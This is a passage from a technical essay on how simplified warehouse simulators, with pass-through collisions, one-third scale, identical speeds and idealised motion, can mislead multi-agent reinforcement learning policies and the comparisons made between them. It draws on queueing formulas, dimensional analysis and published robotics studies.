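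Muratore and colleagues also show that the inflated score falls, or at least does not rise, as training uses more draws. More draws help only with errors that vary from draw to draw. According to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), the measure concerns a target that comes from the same distribution as the training simulators. If no training simulator has blocked aisles, a building that has them lies outside the distribution, and ten thousand more episodes would not change the error.

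Optimisers exploited faults in simulators well before modern reinforcement learning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from programs that imitate natural selection by copying and varying the designs with the highest scores. In the 1990s, Karl Sims used this approach to evolve virtual creatures that could swim. His simulator computed motion with a simple method whose errors accumulated during fast movement. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and gained enough energy from these errors to travel at impossible speeds.

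In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store as a number. The stored value rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a landing with no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

Lehman and colleagues were looking for surprises when they chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection doesn't indicate how often this happens. The researchers' results also looked absurd, which made the problem easier to notice. A warehouse designer may not have that advantage, because a picker that always takes the nearer aisle looks reasonable.

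### Teams that learn the same mistake

With several learners, the chance of a blocked aisle depends on their policies. Suppose ten pickers choose between the two aisles at the same time, and each additional picker in the near aisle raises everyone else's chance of a blockage there by 5 percentage points. If all ten learned in a simulator without blocking, they all go to the near aisle, where each has a 45% chance of a blockage and the average trip takes 38 seconds. The average would be lower if they all went to the far aisle, and lowest, at 28.2 seconds, if three went to the near aisle and seven to the far one. A manager who had measured blockages under the old rules, with pickers spread around the building, would have seen a much smaller $p$ and might have thought the simplification safe.

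In a team, a wrong assumption can also affect a policy indirectly, because each policy adapts to partners that trained under the same error. For example, an AGV may learn to expect a picker at the shelf soon after it arrives, because the pickers learned to walk through one another. In a building where pickers have to queue, the AGV's timing will be wrong even if nothing blocks the AGV itself. Correcting the assumption for the AGV alone would not fix this, because the AGV learned its timing from how those pickers behaved.

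Partners can become this specialised without any error in the simulated physics. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that policies may fail to cooperate even with policies trained by the same algorithm from a different random seed.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies but far worse with a program that imitated human players. Agents trained with a different imitation of human players did much better with the same program. The kitchen and its rules stayed the same, so the drop came from the change of partner. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

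Small errors can also matter more in a team. For a single picker, moving $p$ from just below 0.25 to just above it reduces the return by almost nothing. More generally, Lobel and Parr show that the best policy for the simulator falls short of the best real policy by at most twice the largest gap between simulated and real returns. This bound holds for one decision-maker, or for a team that a single program optimises for a common reward, but not for workers who each pursue their own reward, as the pickers and AGVs in the Dematic and Edinburgh project do.

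*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) constructs a game to show that a small change in the environment can greatly change how agents behave. A fisherman and a law-enforcement agency each choose the best response to the other, and one number describes their environment. They can settle into behaviour that leads to no punishments when that number is 0.051, but into behaviour that ends with the fisherman losing his licence when it is 0.049. The example doesn't show that such jumps are common.

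*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) argues that interactions between agents generally amplify small modelling errors, because one agent's unexpected move provokes unexpected responses from the rest. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a team can also absorb an error, for example when a free picker takes over from one stuck in an aisle.

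Joint training does not always make a policy dependent on the partner it trained with. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a single partner across a very large number of computer-generated tasks, and the agents learned to cooperate with partners they had never met. Varying the tasks makes it harder for agents to rely on one partner's habits. But it would not teach pickers to queue if they could walk through each other in every task.

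## Ignored collisions and congestion

Under the *pass-through assumption*, workers can occupy or cross the same space without delay or penalty. Krnjaic and colleagues adopted it for their person-to-goods simulator. In the two-aisle example, this assumption leads the policy to choose the near aisle every time.

### How often workers would meet

The large layout has 22 aisles and 24 workers (8 pickers and 16 AGVs). Suppose that each worker is in an aisle chosen at random. Each of the other 23 workers is outside a given worker's aisle with probability 21/22, so the chance that at least one of them shares it is

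$$1 - \left(\frac{21}{22}\right)^{23} \approx 0.66$$

The same formula gives about 55% for the two-area layout, 83% for the medium one, and over 99.9% for the fast-pick area, where 12 workers share only two aisles.

Some of these meetings are intended, because a picker and an AGV have to be at the same shelf to load an item. Leaving them out makes little difference, because if one of the 23 is the worker's intended partner, there is still a 64% chance that one of the other 22 is in the aisle. However, two workers in the same aisle may be at opposite ends, or the aisle may be wide enough for them to pass.

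Real assignments are not random either. If half of all visits go to five popular aisles and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining 17, the chance of sharing an aisle rises to about 70%, and the average number of other workers in the aisle rises from 1.0 to 1.5. Zoning reduces sharing because pickers then rarely meet each other, and AGVs spend part of their time outside the aisles making deliveries. The 66% is therefore only a rough guide, but it suggests that the simulator ignores a common event.

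In version 2 of the paper, a picker cannot choose a shelf that another picker is already going to serve, but pickers can still walk through each other on the way to different shelves. The published rules for AGVs have no similar restriction, so two AGVs whose orders include the same popular item can choose the same shelf at the same time.

### Other rules for contact

In RWARE, the grid simulator of Papoudakis and colleagues, robots cannot share a cell. According to its documentation, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning environment*, the simulator resolves conflicts so that as many robots as possible can keep moving. When two robots try to enter the same cell, the one that is also blocking others has priority, and any remaining ties are broken arbitrarily. The robot that has to wait loses time, so a policy can learn to avoid busy corridors. But training does little to discourage near misses,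 because the simulator resolves every conflict and robots are never damaged.

Jumanji, a library of simulators, has its own version of RWARE in which a collision ends the episode. According to *Differences in performance using Jumanji's version of RWARE*, from the documentation of the MARL library Mava, this made it easier for robots to get stuck in poor policies that always ended episodes early. The sparse reward probably explains this, because a robot earns nothing until it delivers a requested shelf. Early in training, almost every episode therefore scores zero, whether or not it ends in a collision. The robots have little reason to stop colliding, and the short episodes leave them few chances to make a first delivery.

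Mava's developers also trained robots in a modified version that lets several robots occupy one cell. They consider this closer to the original RWARE than ending the episode when robots collide, although it removes blocking altogether. Results for what looks like the same warehouse task can therefore come from environments with three different collision rules.

Path-finding research usually forbids two kinds of collision. If $p_i(t)$ is the location of robot $i$ at step $t$, robots $i$ and $j$ collide when

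$$p_i(t) = p_j(t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad p_i(t+1) = p_j(t) \;\text{ and }\; p_j(t+1) = p_i(t)$$

The left-hand condition means that two robots are in the same place, and the right-hand one that they swap places. Without the rule against swapping, two robots could drive through each other in a one-lane aisle, because they would never be in the same cell at the same step. *CARVS* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) applies both rules to a simulated warehouse where robots and people work together.

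A policy trained under these rules can learn to wait at a junction or take another aisle. But the rules let a robot enter a cell as another leaves it, so the policy can also learn to send robots in tight columns, which would be unsafe for machines that need braking distance. In Li and colleagues' simulator, the rules apply only between robots, so people never block robots or each other.

Simulators with continuous motion need a rule for what a collision does to a moving body. VMAS pushes bodies apart with a force, and physics engines compute contact forces in more detail. A policy can learn to push under such rules, as the care robot did with its wheelchair. In some simulators, a body slides along whatever it hits.

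### Robots that slid along walls

The clearest measurement of how a contact rule affects results comes from a study of a single robot moving among fixed obstacles. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) examined Habitat, a simulator of building interiors used for a public navigation contest that year. In Habitat, a robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping. Several other simulators did the same, because sliding makes it easier for a person to steer.

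The robot receives the position of a goal and images from a camera. At each step it can turn 30 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. The contest scored robots on success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of trips, $S_i$ is 1 if trip $i$ succeeded and 0 otherwise, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route, and $p_i$ is the distance the robot travelled. Habitat measured a slide as a straight line from its start to its end, even if that line went through a wall. Policies learned to exploit this by cutting corners along routes that no physical robot could take.

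Kadian and colleagues trained nine policies in simulation, using different camera inputs and training settings. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three ways and scanned each arrangement to make a virtual copy. They ran every policy on the same trips with a physical robot in the room and a simulated one in the copies. Each robot made 405 trips, and the physical trips took about 40 hours.

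The researchers calculated the correlation between the nine policies' simulated and physical scores. A value near 1 means that the simulator is a good guide to how the policies compare on the robot, and a value near 0 means that it is no guide. They also checked all 36 pairs of policies for *rank reversals*, where the policy that did better in the simulator did worse on the robot.

| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
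|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Rank reversals by SPL | 9 | 5 |

With sliding enabled, all but one of the policies reached the goal on nearly every simulated trip, but their success on the physical robot varied widely.

Both columns use the same policies and physical results, but the simulator settings used for testing differ. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and random motor error, and the best had neither. The contest's setting also had no motor error, so the columns differ only in sliding. The higher correlations may be slightly too high, since the researchers selected the setting that gave the best match for these same nine policies. With so few policies, the exact values are also uncertain.

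It is less clear whether training with sliding made policies perform worse on physical robots. Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding fail disastrously in the real world, because a physical robot's bump sensors stop it on contact. But the three policies trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61 on the physical robot, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it. The best policy, at 0.74, had trained without sliding. The groups also differed in motor error, which only the policies without sliding had trained with.

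The policies' dependence on sliding was more visible in a larger simulated test, which used scans of real homes, offices and other furnished buildings. Turning sliding off in this test reduced average SPL from 0.61 to 0.34 for the policies trained with sliding, and from 0.63 to 0.46 for those trained without it. The dependence may have been less visible in the small room because it had fewer corners where sliding could shorten the route.

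There is therefore stronger evidence that a wrong contact rule makes simulated comparisons unreliable than that it makes robots perform worse. This matters for the Dematic and Edinburgh project, whose main result is a simulated comparison under a more lenient rule. In the two-area layout of version 2, the best learned policy's pick rate was 18.6% higher than that of Pick, Don't Move, but its pickers travelled 49% further. If workers had to wait for each other in the single corridor between the areas, some of that extra travel would probably take longer than it did in the simulator. In other layouts, blocking could hurt the heuristics more. Follow Me, for example, sends each picker around with a group of AGVs, which would have to queue in a narrow aisle. The pick rates do not show which controller blocking would hurt more.

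### Leaving collisions to the traffic software

In version 2, Krnjaic and colleagues list pass-through among the assumptions that reduce the simulator's computing load, and say future work will relax them. Another possible defence is that separate traffic software prevents collisions in a real warehouse. This division of work is common. *MRTA-Sim* (2025) describes multi-robot systems in which one layer assigns tasks, each robot plans and follows its own route, and groups of robots then resolve conflicts and reduce deadlocks.

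The defence is sound for collisions, but it does not cover the waiting that traffic software causes, which the simulator also leaves out. Version 1 deducted 0.05 for each five-second step, so a ten-second wait would have cancelled the 0.1 a picker earned for a pick. The reward never included this penalty. Adding traffic software after training would not correct what the policies had learned, because the software carries out the trips they choose.

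Some choices leave the software unable to find a route. Li and colleagues point out that a robot standing at a shelf in a narrow aisle can block all access to the shelves beyond it. They prove that a suitable planner can still complete every task if every shelf and packing station is reachable, every stop eventually ends, and no two robots have the same destination at the same time. There must also be at least as many junctions as robots, not counting shelves and packing stations. The proof allows unlimited time, so it does not guarantee any particular pick rate. The published rules for AGVs in the Dematic and Edinburgh simulator do not guarantee that robots will always have different destinations.

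Traffic software can also fail. In *RMF Traffic occasionally fails to manage multiple robots*, jkeshav-bvignesh describes sending several robots to the same place under RMF, an open-source system for coordinating fleets. The robots usually paused, slowed down or moved in and out of the destination until all of them had finished. Occasionally the negotiation failed, in one case with six robots. This is one user's report and does not show how often such failures happen in working warehouses.

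Task assignment can account for conflicts between robots. In *Collision-aware Task Assignment for Multi-Robot Systems* (Wu, Varadharajan and Beltrame, 2019), robots bid for tasks in an auction. Each robot predicts whether it is on course to collide with another and includes the result in the reward it calculates for the task. A warehouse simulator could similarly account for congestion without modelling contact, by adding a delay to each trip that depends on how many workers are in the aisle.

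### Deadlocks in TA-RWARE

The Edinburgh group's companion simulator, TA-RWARE, does include blocking. AGVs and pickers choose locations, and a standard search routine plans their routes, much as in the Dematic simulator. According to the documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *task-assignment-robotic-warehouse*, a worker whose path conflicts with another's current or future position computes a new route that accounts for the others' current positions.

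Sometimes no new route exists, such as when two AGVs meet head-on in a narrow aisle with other vehicles behind them. This is a *deadlock*, in which each worker is waiting for another to move. TA-RWARE gives a stuck worker a fixed number of steps to find a way out, then lets it choose another destination. The worker is still in the same place, so the new destination helps only if it sends the worker in an unblocked direction.

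Unlike in the Dematic simulator, the lost time can affect what the policies learn. In the documentation's sample output, every worker receives −0.001 in a single step, apparently as a time penalty. A deadlocked AGV would accumulate these penalties and receive its delivery reward later, with a larger discount. Training can therefore make the policies less likely to choose combinations of destinations that tend to block an aisle.

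Workers that share a network may be especially prone to deadlocks. In one TA-RWARE setting, all workers receive the same observation. A shared network then gives every AGV the same probabilities for each destination, so several are likely to head for the same part of the building. When agents shared a network, Papoudakis and colleagues added each agent's identity to its input so that the network could behave differently for each one. AGVs can then spread out, but they still have to learn to do it.

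Pass-through hides this weakness, so a comparison between shared and separate networks under that assumption leaves out one of the main drawbacks of sharing.

### How congestion grows with traffic

Adding the same fixed delay to every trip would not represent congestion well, because waiting times grow faster than traffic. Suppose that a narrow aisle holds one worker at a time, that each worker stays for $S$ seconds, and that workers arrive at random. If the aisle is occupied for a fraction $\rho$ of the time, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before entering as

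$$W = \frac{\rho\, S}{2(1-\rho)}$$

If workers stay for 30 seconds and one arrives every minute on average, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the average wait is 15 seconds. If one arrives every 37.5 seconds, $\rho$ is 0.8 and the average wait is 60 seconds, so 60% more traffic makes the wait four times as long. A real fleet would not behave exactly like this, because it has a limited number of workers and they may choose another aisle. But a delay that is right for a small fleet is likely to be too short for a large one.

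In an extreme case from Li and colleagues' simulations, warehouse robots have to stand still while they wait for people to load or unload them, and so become obstacles for other robots. In some scenarios, conventional planners completed less than 10% as many tasks as they did at their best. This is partly because robots physically block each other, and partly because the planner has a fixed time to find collision-free routes for the whole fleet. If it fails, every robot stands still for that step. Blocked aisles make the calculation harder, so a local hold-up can stop the entire warehouse. Better software can avoid some of this loss. Li and colleagues report far fewer such timeouts with their own method, which can swap tasks between robots.

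*Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) gives results for fleets of different sizes. It tested one controller on the layouts of six real warehouses and one invented warehouse.

| Robots | Orders per robot per hour | Orders per hour in total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16.9 | 135 |
| 13 | 14.7 | 191 |
| 16 (invented layout) | 17.0 | 272 |
| 17 | 16.4 | 279 |
| 19 | 14.2 | 269 |
| 32 | 9.5 | 305 |
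| 65 | 11.9 | 775 |

The two largest fleets completed the fewest orders per robot, which is consistent with congestion. But the layouts differ, and the fleet of 65 completed more orders per robot than the fleet of 32, so fleet size cannot be the only cause. Measuring its effect alone would require adding robots to one building while keeping everything else the same.

### Policies that learn from congestion

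The best place to put a shelf can depend on how busy the travel lanes are. *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations* (2026) concerns warehouses that store shelves in dense blocks, where robots often have to move several shelves to reach the one they need. They can take the obstructing shelves to other blocks, which puts more robots in the lanes, or shuffle them within the block, which keeps the lanes clear but takes longer. In a simulator that lets robots pass through each other, extra robots in the lanes would cause no delay, so training would favour taking shelves to other blocks more often than is sensible in a busy warehouse.

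The best balance also changes during operation, as demand and congestion shift, so the paper's method adjusts it continuously. It raises and lowers the planner's settings slightly in a regular wave, measures how throughput responds, and moves the settings in the direction that increases it. This increased throughput by an average of 5.0% across different maps and fleet sizes, and by 8.4% when conditions changed. The method needs no model of congestion because it responds to measured throughput. But the effects of a change take minutes to appear, and the method adjusts only a few settings of an existing planner, so it could not train a complete policy.

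Reinforcement learning can also improve traffic directly if the simulator includes robots blocking one another. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, a conventional planner finds routes for the robots one at a time, and each robot must avoid the routes already planned. The order matters because later robots must fit their routes into the remaining space. A neural network learns to choose this order, and the process repeats as robots receive new tasks.

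The network learned to give priority to robots in congested areas and to steer others away, which opened paths and cleared severe deadlocks. Throughput was on average 25% higher than when the same planner used random priority orders. MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* presents the 25% as a gain over traditional algorithms too, but the paper gives that figure only for the comparison with random orders. The paper also reports that the method had the highest total throughput of all the methods tested.

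All these results come from simulation, and MIT News describes the system as still far from use in real warehouses. The network does not assign tasks to robots, but the researchers want to add this because task assignment affects congestion. The Dematic and Edinburgh policies choose where workers go, so they could reduce congestion in the same way, but only if their training included the delays that crowding causes.

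## Scaled distances, scaled speeds and idealised motion

Trips in the Dematic and Edinburgh simulator would take less time than real ones, even in empty aisles. The building is at one-third scale, and every worker moves at 1.66 metres per second. Krnjaic and colleagues mention no extra time for turning, speeding up or braking. Such simplifications mislead a policy mainly when they change how long some activities take relative to others, as in the earlier choice between waiting for an AGV and walking to one.

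### When a smaller building is harmless

Suppose controllers A and B need times $T_A$ and $T_B$ to complete the same orders. If the simulator divides every duration by the same factor $s$, the times become $T_A/s$ and $T_B/s$. Both pick rates are then too high by a factor of $s$, but the faster controller is still faster by the same percentage.

The ranking can change if only the walks shrink. Suppose that at full size A walks for $\Delta W$ longer than B but saves $\Delta H$ on other activities, such as handling items. A is really faster when $\Delta W < \Delta H$. In the simulator it is faster when $\Delta W/s < \Delta H$, so the simulator wrongly prefers A whenever

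$$\Delta H < \Delta W < s\,\Delta H$$

At one-third scale, $s$ is 3, so a policy can gain in the simulator by adding almost three minutes of walking, measured at full size, to save only one minute of something else.

Engineers use *dimensional analysis* to compare systems of different sizes. It replaces quantities that have units with ratios that have none. A result called the Buckingham π theorem gives the number of ratios needed: the number of quantities minus the number of independent units. For a simple picking job, the quantities are the walking distance $d$, the speed $v$, the handling time $h$ and the total time $T$. They involve two units, metres and seconds, so two ratios are enough:

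$$\frac{Tv}{d} = f\!\left(\frac{hv}{d}\right)$$

The ratio $hv/d$ is the handling time $h$ divided by the walking time $d/v$. Two buildings of different sizes pose the same problem if this ratio is the same in both. If a designer cuts $d$ to a third but keeps $v$ the same, $h$ must also fall to a third, so ten seconds of handling becomes 3.3 seconds. Cutting $v$ to a third instead of $h$ would also preserve the ratio, but walks would take as long as in the full-size building, so the smaller scale would save no training time.

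### Activities with their own clocks

Many durations in a real warehouse, such as the time between customers' orders, do not depend on the size of the building. Suppose a picker needs 45 seconds per order-line, nearly all of it for walking, and a new line arrives about once a minute, at random. The picker is busy 75% of the time, and by the queueing formula used above for a narrow aisle, each line waits an average of 67.5 seconds before the picker starts on it. If walks shrink to a third but orders arrive as before, the picker needs 15 seconds per line and is busy only 25% of the time. The average wait falls to 2.5 seconds, so a threefold cut in walking time shortens the wait 27-fold. A policy trained under these conditions would rarely encounter a backlog. The Dematic and Edinburgh project avoids this problem, since each episode has a fixed set of 80 orders and the paper describes no arrival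 times.

Shortening trips in a simulator without shortening battery times changes how charging interrupts work. Suppose an AGV runs for four hours and then charges for one. If a typical trip takes 60 seconds, the AGV makes 240 trips between charges and misses 60 during each charge. If trips take 20 seconds, it makes 720 and misses 180. The AGV is available 80% of the time in both cases, but with the shorter trips, charging breaks occur a third as often per trip and each one disrupts three times as many trips.

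The discount factor also sets a time scale, because it applies once per decision step. With a factor of 0.99 and five-second steps, a reward loses half its value in a little under six minutes, which is enough time for 11 trips of 30 seconds in the full-size building or 34 trips of 10 seconds in the smaller one. A policy trained in the smaller building therefore gives more weight to what happens many trips ahead. To match the full-size weighting, a designer would have to lower the factor to $0.99^3$, or about 0.97.

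Shrinking the walks may even have encouraged the learned pickers to race each other. Shorter walks cut the time penalties in an episode to about a third, but the reward for a pick stays at 0.1, so finishing the orders early matters less relative to reaching an AGV before a colleague does. Nobody has tested this by training the same policies at full scale.

The simulator also gives pickers and AGVs the same speed, and changing the scale would not correct that. If both are 60 metres from a shelf, they arrive together after 36 seconds. If the real AGV moves at 1 metre per second, it arrives 24 seconds after the picker. A policy that learned to send a picker and an AGV that are equally far from the shelf would regularly leave the picker waiting.

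### The Dematic building at full size

At one-third scale, 1.66 metres per second corresponds to 4.98 metres per second in the real building, or about 18 kilometres per hour. Few people could run that fast for long, even without stopping to pick goods.

The walking distances in version 1 appear to be in full-size metres. The eight learned pickers averaged 139.98 order-lines an hour each, so they took about 1,286 seconds to pick an episode's 400 lines. At 1.66 metres per second, a picker who never stopped would cover about 2,135 metres in that time, but the paper reports 2,299 metres and 688 seconds of idle time. That leaves about 598 seconds for walking, so the pickers averaged about 3.8 metres per second while they moved. This is more than twice the stated speed but below its full-size equivalent of 4.98 metres per second.

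The scaling made training much faster. An episode of 1,286 seconds has about 257 decision steps, and version 1 trained for 8,000 episodes. At the simulator's reported speed of 47.51 steps per second, a training run takes about 12 hours. A full-size building would need about 36 hours, and the researchers repeated the training with eight random seeds. These times are rough because early episodes take longer.

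The same calculation gives an episode of about 1,584 seconds for Pick, Don't Move and 1,142 seconds for Follow Me. Loading is instantaneous and there are no order arrivals or charging, so all this time is spent travelling or waiting for somebody who is travelling. Restoring the full distances would therefore make all three episodes about three times as long and leave the percentage differences unchanged, apart from rounding to the decision step.

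Suppose now that each line needs ten seconds of handling. Each picker handles an average of 50 lines, so this adds 500 seconds to every episode. If $T_H$ is the learned policy's time at one-third scale, $T_P$ is the time for Pick, Don't Move, $s$ is the factor that restores the walks and $h$ is the handling time per line, the learned policy's advantage is

$$\frac{sT_P + 50h}{sT_H + 50h} - 1$$

The table gives the results for $s = 1$ (walks at one-third length) and $s = 3$ (walks at full length). HSNAC is the learned policy in version 1.

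| Handling per line | Walks | HSNAC's lead over Pick, Don't Move | Follow Me's lead over HSNAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either length | 23.2% | 12.6% |
| 10 seconds | One-third length | 16.7% | 8.7% |
| 10 seconds | Full length | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| 30 seconds | One-third length | 10.7% | 5.4% |
| 30 seconds | Full length | 16.7% | 8.7% |

Ten seconds of handling in the small building has the same effect on the percentages as 30 seconds in the full-size one, because the percentages depend only on the ratio of handling time to walking time.

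The assumption of instant loading had hidden the scaling problem. If a handling time of ten seconds is realistic, the published lead of 23.2% is 2.7 percentage points too high. Adding the handling time but leaving the building at one-third scale would give 16.7%, which is 3.8 points too low and so a worse estimate than the published one.

This first-order estimate holds every worker's route fixed and assumes that handling adds directly to the length of the episode. Some handling might instead overlap with pickers' idle time. Pickers under Pick, Don't Move were idle for about 1,085 seconds, much longer than pickers under the learned policy, so more of their handling might overlap, which would reduce the learned policy's lead. However, a picker in a busy zone handles more than 50 lines and could delay the whole episode. The estimate adds the same time for every controller, so it cannot change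 their ranking. A policy retrained with handling times might choose different routes.

### Turning, speeding up and braking

Grid simulators usually let a robot turn instantly and cross each cell in the same time. A *kinodynamic model* instead includes limits on turning, speed and acceleration. For a robot with top speed $v$ and acceleration $a$ that starts and ends at rest, a straight trip of length $d$ takes

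$$t = \frac{d}{v} + \frac{v}{a}$$

as long as the trip is long enough for the robot to reach top speed. The second term is the time lost to speeding up and braking.

A robot with a top speed of 0.5 metres per second, an acceleration of 0.4 metres per second squared and a turning rate of 30 degrees per second loses 1.25 seconds on each straight stretch by speeding up from rest and braking to a stop, and takes 3 seconds to make a right-angle turn. A five-metre route with two turns therefore takes 19.75 seconds, while a straight nine-metre route takes 19.25. In a simulator with instant turns and constant speed, the times would be 10 and 18 seconds. A policy choosing between shelves at the ends of these routes would strongly favour the five-metre route in that simulator, although a real robot would reach the other shelf half a second sooner.

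Adding acceleration to a scaled-down building makes the delay from speeding up and braking too large relative to travel time. At 1.66 metres per second, with an illustrative acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, the delay is 3.3 seconds per trip. That adds 18% to the time for a 30-metre trip, but 55% at one-third scale. A policy trained in the scaled-down building would avoid short trips more than it should.

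### Robots that run late

Small timing errors can also lead to collisions. In *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Real Robot Dynamics and Interdependent Tasks*, Lehoux-Lebacque, Silander and colleagues at NAVER LABS (2024) studied large robots that carry heavy goods through narrow aisles. The researchers planned routes for four simulated robots as if the robots could reach full speed instantly, then ran the plans with realistic acceleration. All 100 scenarios ended in a collision within five minutes, half of them within one minute.

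The collisions resulted from small delays that added up. The robots' top speed was only 0.2 metres per second, so the formula above gives a loss of 0.8 seconds per stop for a loaded robot and 0.4 seconds for an empty one. The robots stopped at the end of every segment of their route, so loaded robots fell further and further behind empty ones. The test had no mechanism to make a robot wait when another was late.

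Even an accurate model of acceleration did not remove the problem. In another simulation, Lehoux-Lebacque and colleagues made each segment take up to 10% longer than planned, with 1% the most likely delay. With four robots, the median time to the first collision was two minutes. Reserving each position for four seconds before and after the planned time raised this to six minutes and barely changed the planned duration of the work, but the median time to compute a plan rose from 137 to 592 seconds.

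The team also ran two robots in a real warehouse. The robots deviated from the plan mainly because their pickup and drop-off times varied, not because of an error in the driving model. In a second test, the researchers allowed more time for these actions, and the robots kept much closer to their plans, even though their top speed was four times as high. The Dematic and Edinburgh simulator treats pickups and drop-offs as instantaneous, so it leaves out the main cause of the deviations seen in the warehouse.

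### An execution layer

Many robot fleets use an *execution layer*, software that preserves the order in which robots pass through each location but lets the exact times change. A common type uses an *action dependency graph*, in which each node is one action by one robot, such as moving forward or turning. Links between nodes set the order of each robot's own actions and the order in which different robots pass through the same location. If the plan sends robot 1 through a junction before robot 2, robot 2 waits until robot 1 has left, even if robot 1 is late. The robots cannot deadlock as long as the graph contains no loop of actions that all wait for one another.

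An execution layer therefore prevents a timing error from causing a collision, but the error can still cause a delay, which may be longer than necessary. *WinkTPG* (Yan, Smith and Li, 2025) gives the example of a robot approaching a junction that another robot is about to leave. The second robot will be gone in time, but the graph does not release the junction until that robot has left, so the first robot brakes unnecessarily.

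WinkTPG plans the speeds of all robots together and regularly revises those speeds using the robots' reported positions. In simulations without timing errors, it improved solution quality by up to 51.7% compared with the dependency graph. The researchers measure quality by how much longer the robots take than they would if each had the building to itself, so the improvement appears to be in delays rather than total travel time. In a test with 100 robots on a warehouse map and very small timing errors, the robots stopped and restarted about 15% less often.

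The advantage depends on predictable timing. With simulated errors of up to 0.1 seconds per move on the same map, robots stood idle for slightly longer in total under WinkTPG than under the dependency graph, because the planner had to leave larger safety margins. WinkTPG also ran on six small physical robots, which completed every run once the margins were large enough.

The Dematic and Edinburgh simulator leaves out the time robots spend waiting when traffic software, such as an execution layer, holds them. How long a robot waits depends on both the traffic and how cautiously the layer releases each junction.

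### What idealised motion costs

Comparing the completion times that plans predict does not show how much simplified motion affects performance. Zang, Mannucci and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, set the same tasks for up to eight robots on a grid, on a network of routes and in continuous space. Plans on the route network were 8–18% longer in distance than the continuous ones, but the predicted time until the last robot finished was only about 52–61% as long. The researchers warn that these times are not directly comparable, because only the continuous model limits acceleration. The same caution applies to pick rates from simulators with different motion models.

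A fairer test runs every plan under the same physical conditions, as the SMART testbed for robot path planning does. A server turns the plan into an action dependency graph, a controller on each robot carries out the permitted actions, and a physics engine computes the resulting motion. SMART can simulate thousands of robots.

In *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) used SMART to compare planners with different motion models. The robots had the same speed, acceleration and turning limits as in the five-metre example above. The standard planner ignored turning time, another included it, and a third used a full kinodynamic model. The researchers ran the plans on six maps, including a warehouse, and measured the average time robots took to complete their routes.

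Modelling turns reduced this time by 27–33%, and modelling full kinodynamics reduced it by a further 17–20%. If the further cut is relative to the plans with turns, the combined reduction is 39–46%. The planners with more accurate models did better even when the standard planner solved its simplified problem optimally.

Including turns improved accuracy but reduced the largest number of robots that the planner could handle within 60 seconds by up to 40%. On the warehouse map, full kinodynamics did not significantly improve on turns alone. Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because routes there shared fewer locations, which left less to gain from precise timing. For a warehouse with a similar layout, adding turning time to a simulator may therefore be the best first step.

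In another experiment that supports this, the researchers tried to predict the average execution time from features of each plan. Using the total number of time steps for all robots to reach their goals, the usual measure of plan quality, gave an average error of 17.8%. Using only the number of turns gave 17.9%, and using both reduced the error to 7.0%.

Yan and colleagues identify only one earlier study of this kind, in which Varambally, Li and Koenig (2022) compared motion models for planning in automated warehouses. It covered only warehouse layouts and fewer than 50 robots.

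These systems are all planners rather than learned policies. A planner searches for a good set of routes each time it receives a new problem, whereas a policy is trained on many simulated problems and then responds quickly. The loss of capacity under the 60-second limit does not apply directly to policies, because a more detailed motion model mainly slows their training. But the benefit of realistic motion probably carries over, because both methods optimise for the score in their model. If turning carries no penalty in the simulator, a policy receives the same reward for a straight route as for a zigzag of equal length, so training does not favour the straight one.

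The Dematic and Edinburgh policies could save much less than 27–33%, because they choose destinations and leave the routes to a shortest-path routine. They could learn which destinations are quick to reach, but not how to avoid turns on the way there.

### Learning how long a plan will take

A neural network can estimate realistic travel times without running a physics engine for every plan. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution*, trained one called ExecTimeNet on 28,177 examples from SMART. It takes a plan's dependency graph and each robot's speed, acceleration and turning limits, and predicts a completion time for every action. One part of the network processes each robot's sequence of actions, and another passes information between robots that share a location.

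In simulation the average error was about 2–6%. This held on two maps that were not in the training data and with up to 500 robots, although training had included at most 300. Removing the individual robots' motion limits from the inputs reduced accuracy more than removing any other group of inputs. The robots in these tests had top speeds between 1 and 4 metres per second, which suggests that giving every worker the same speed is a serious simplification for a mixed fleet.

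REMAP, a planning method from the same paper, uses these predictions to choose between candidate plans. It reduced delay by up to 21%, where delay is measured against an ideal in which every robot drives at top speed and never encounters another. Running the network on every candidate worked well for small fleets but often made results worse for large ones, because the planner had time to consider far fewer candidates. REMAP therefore runs the network mainly when a quick estimate doesn't clearly show which plan is better.

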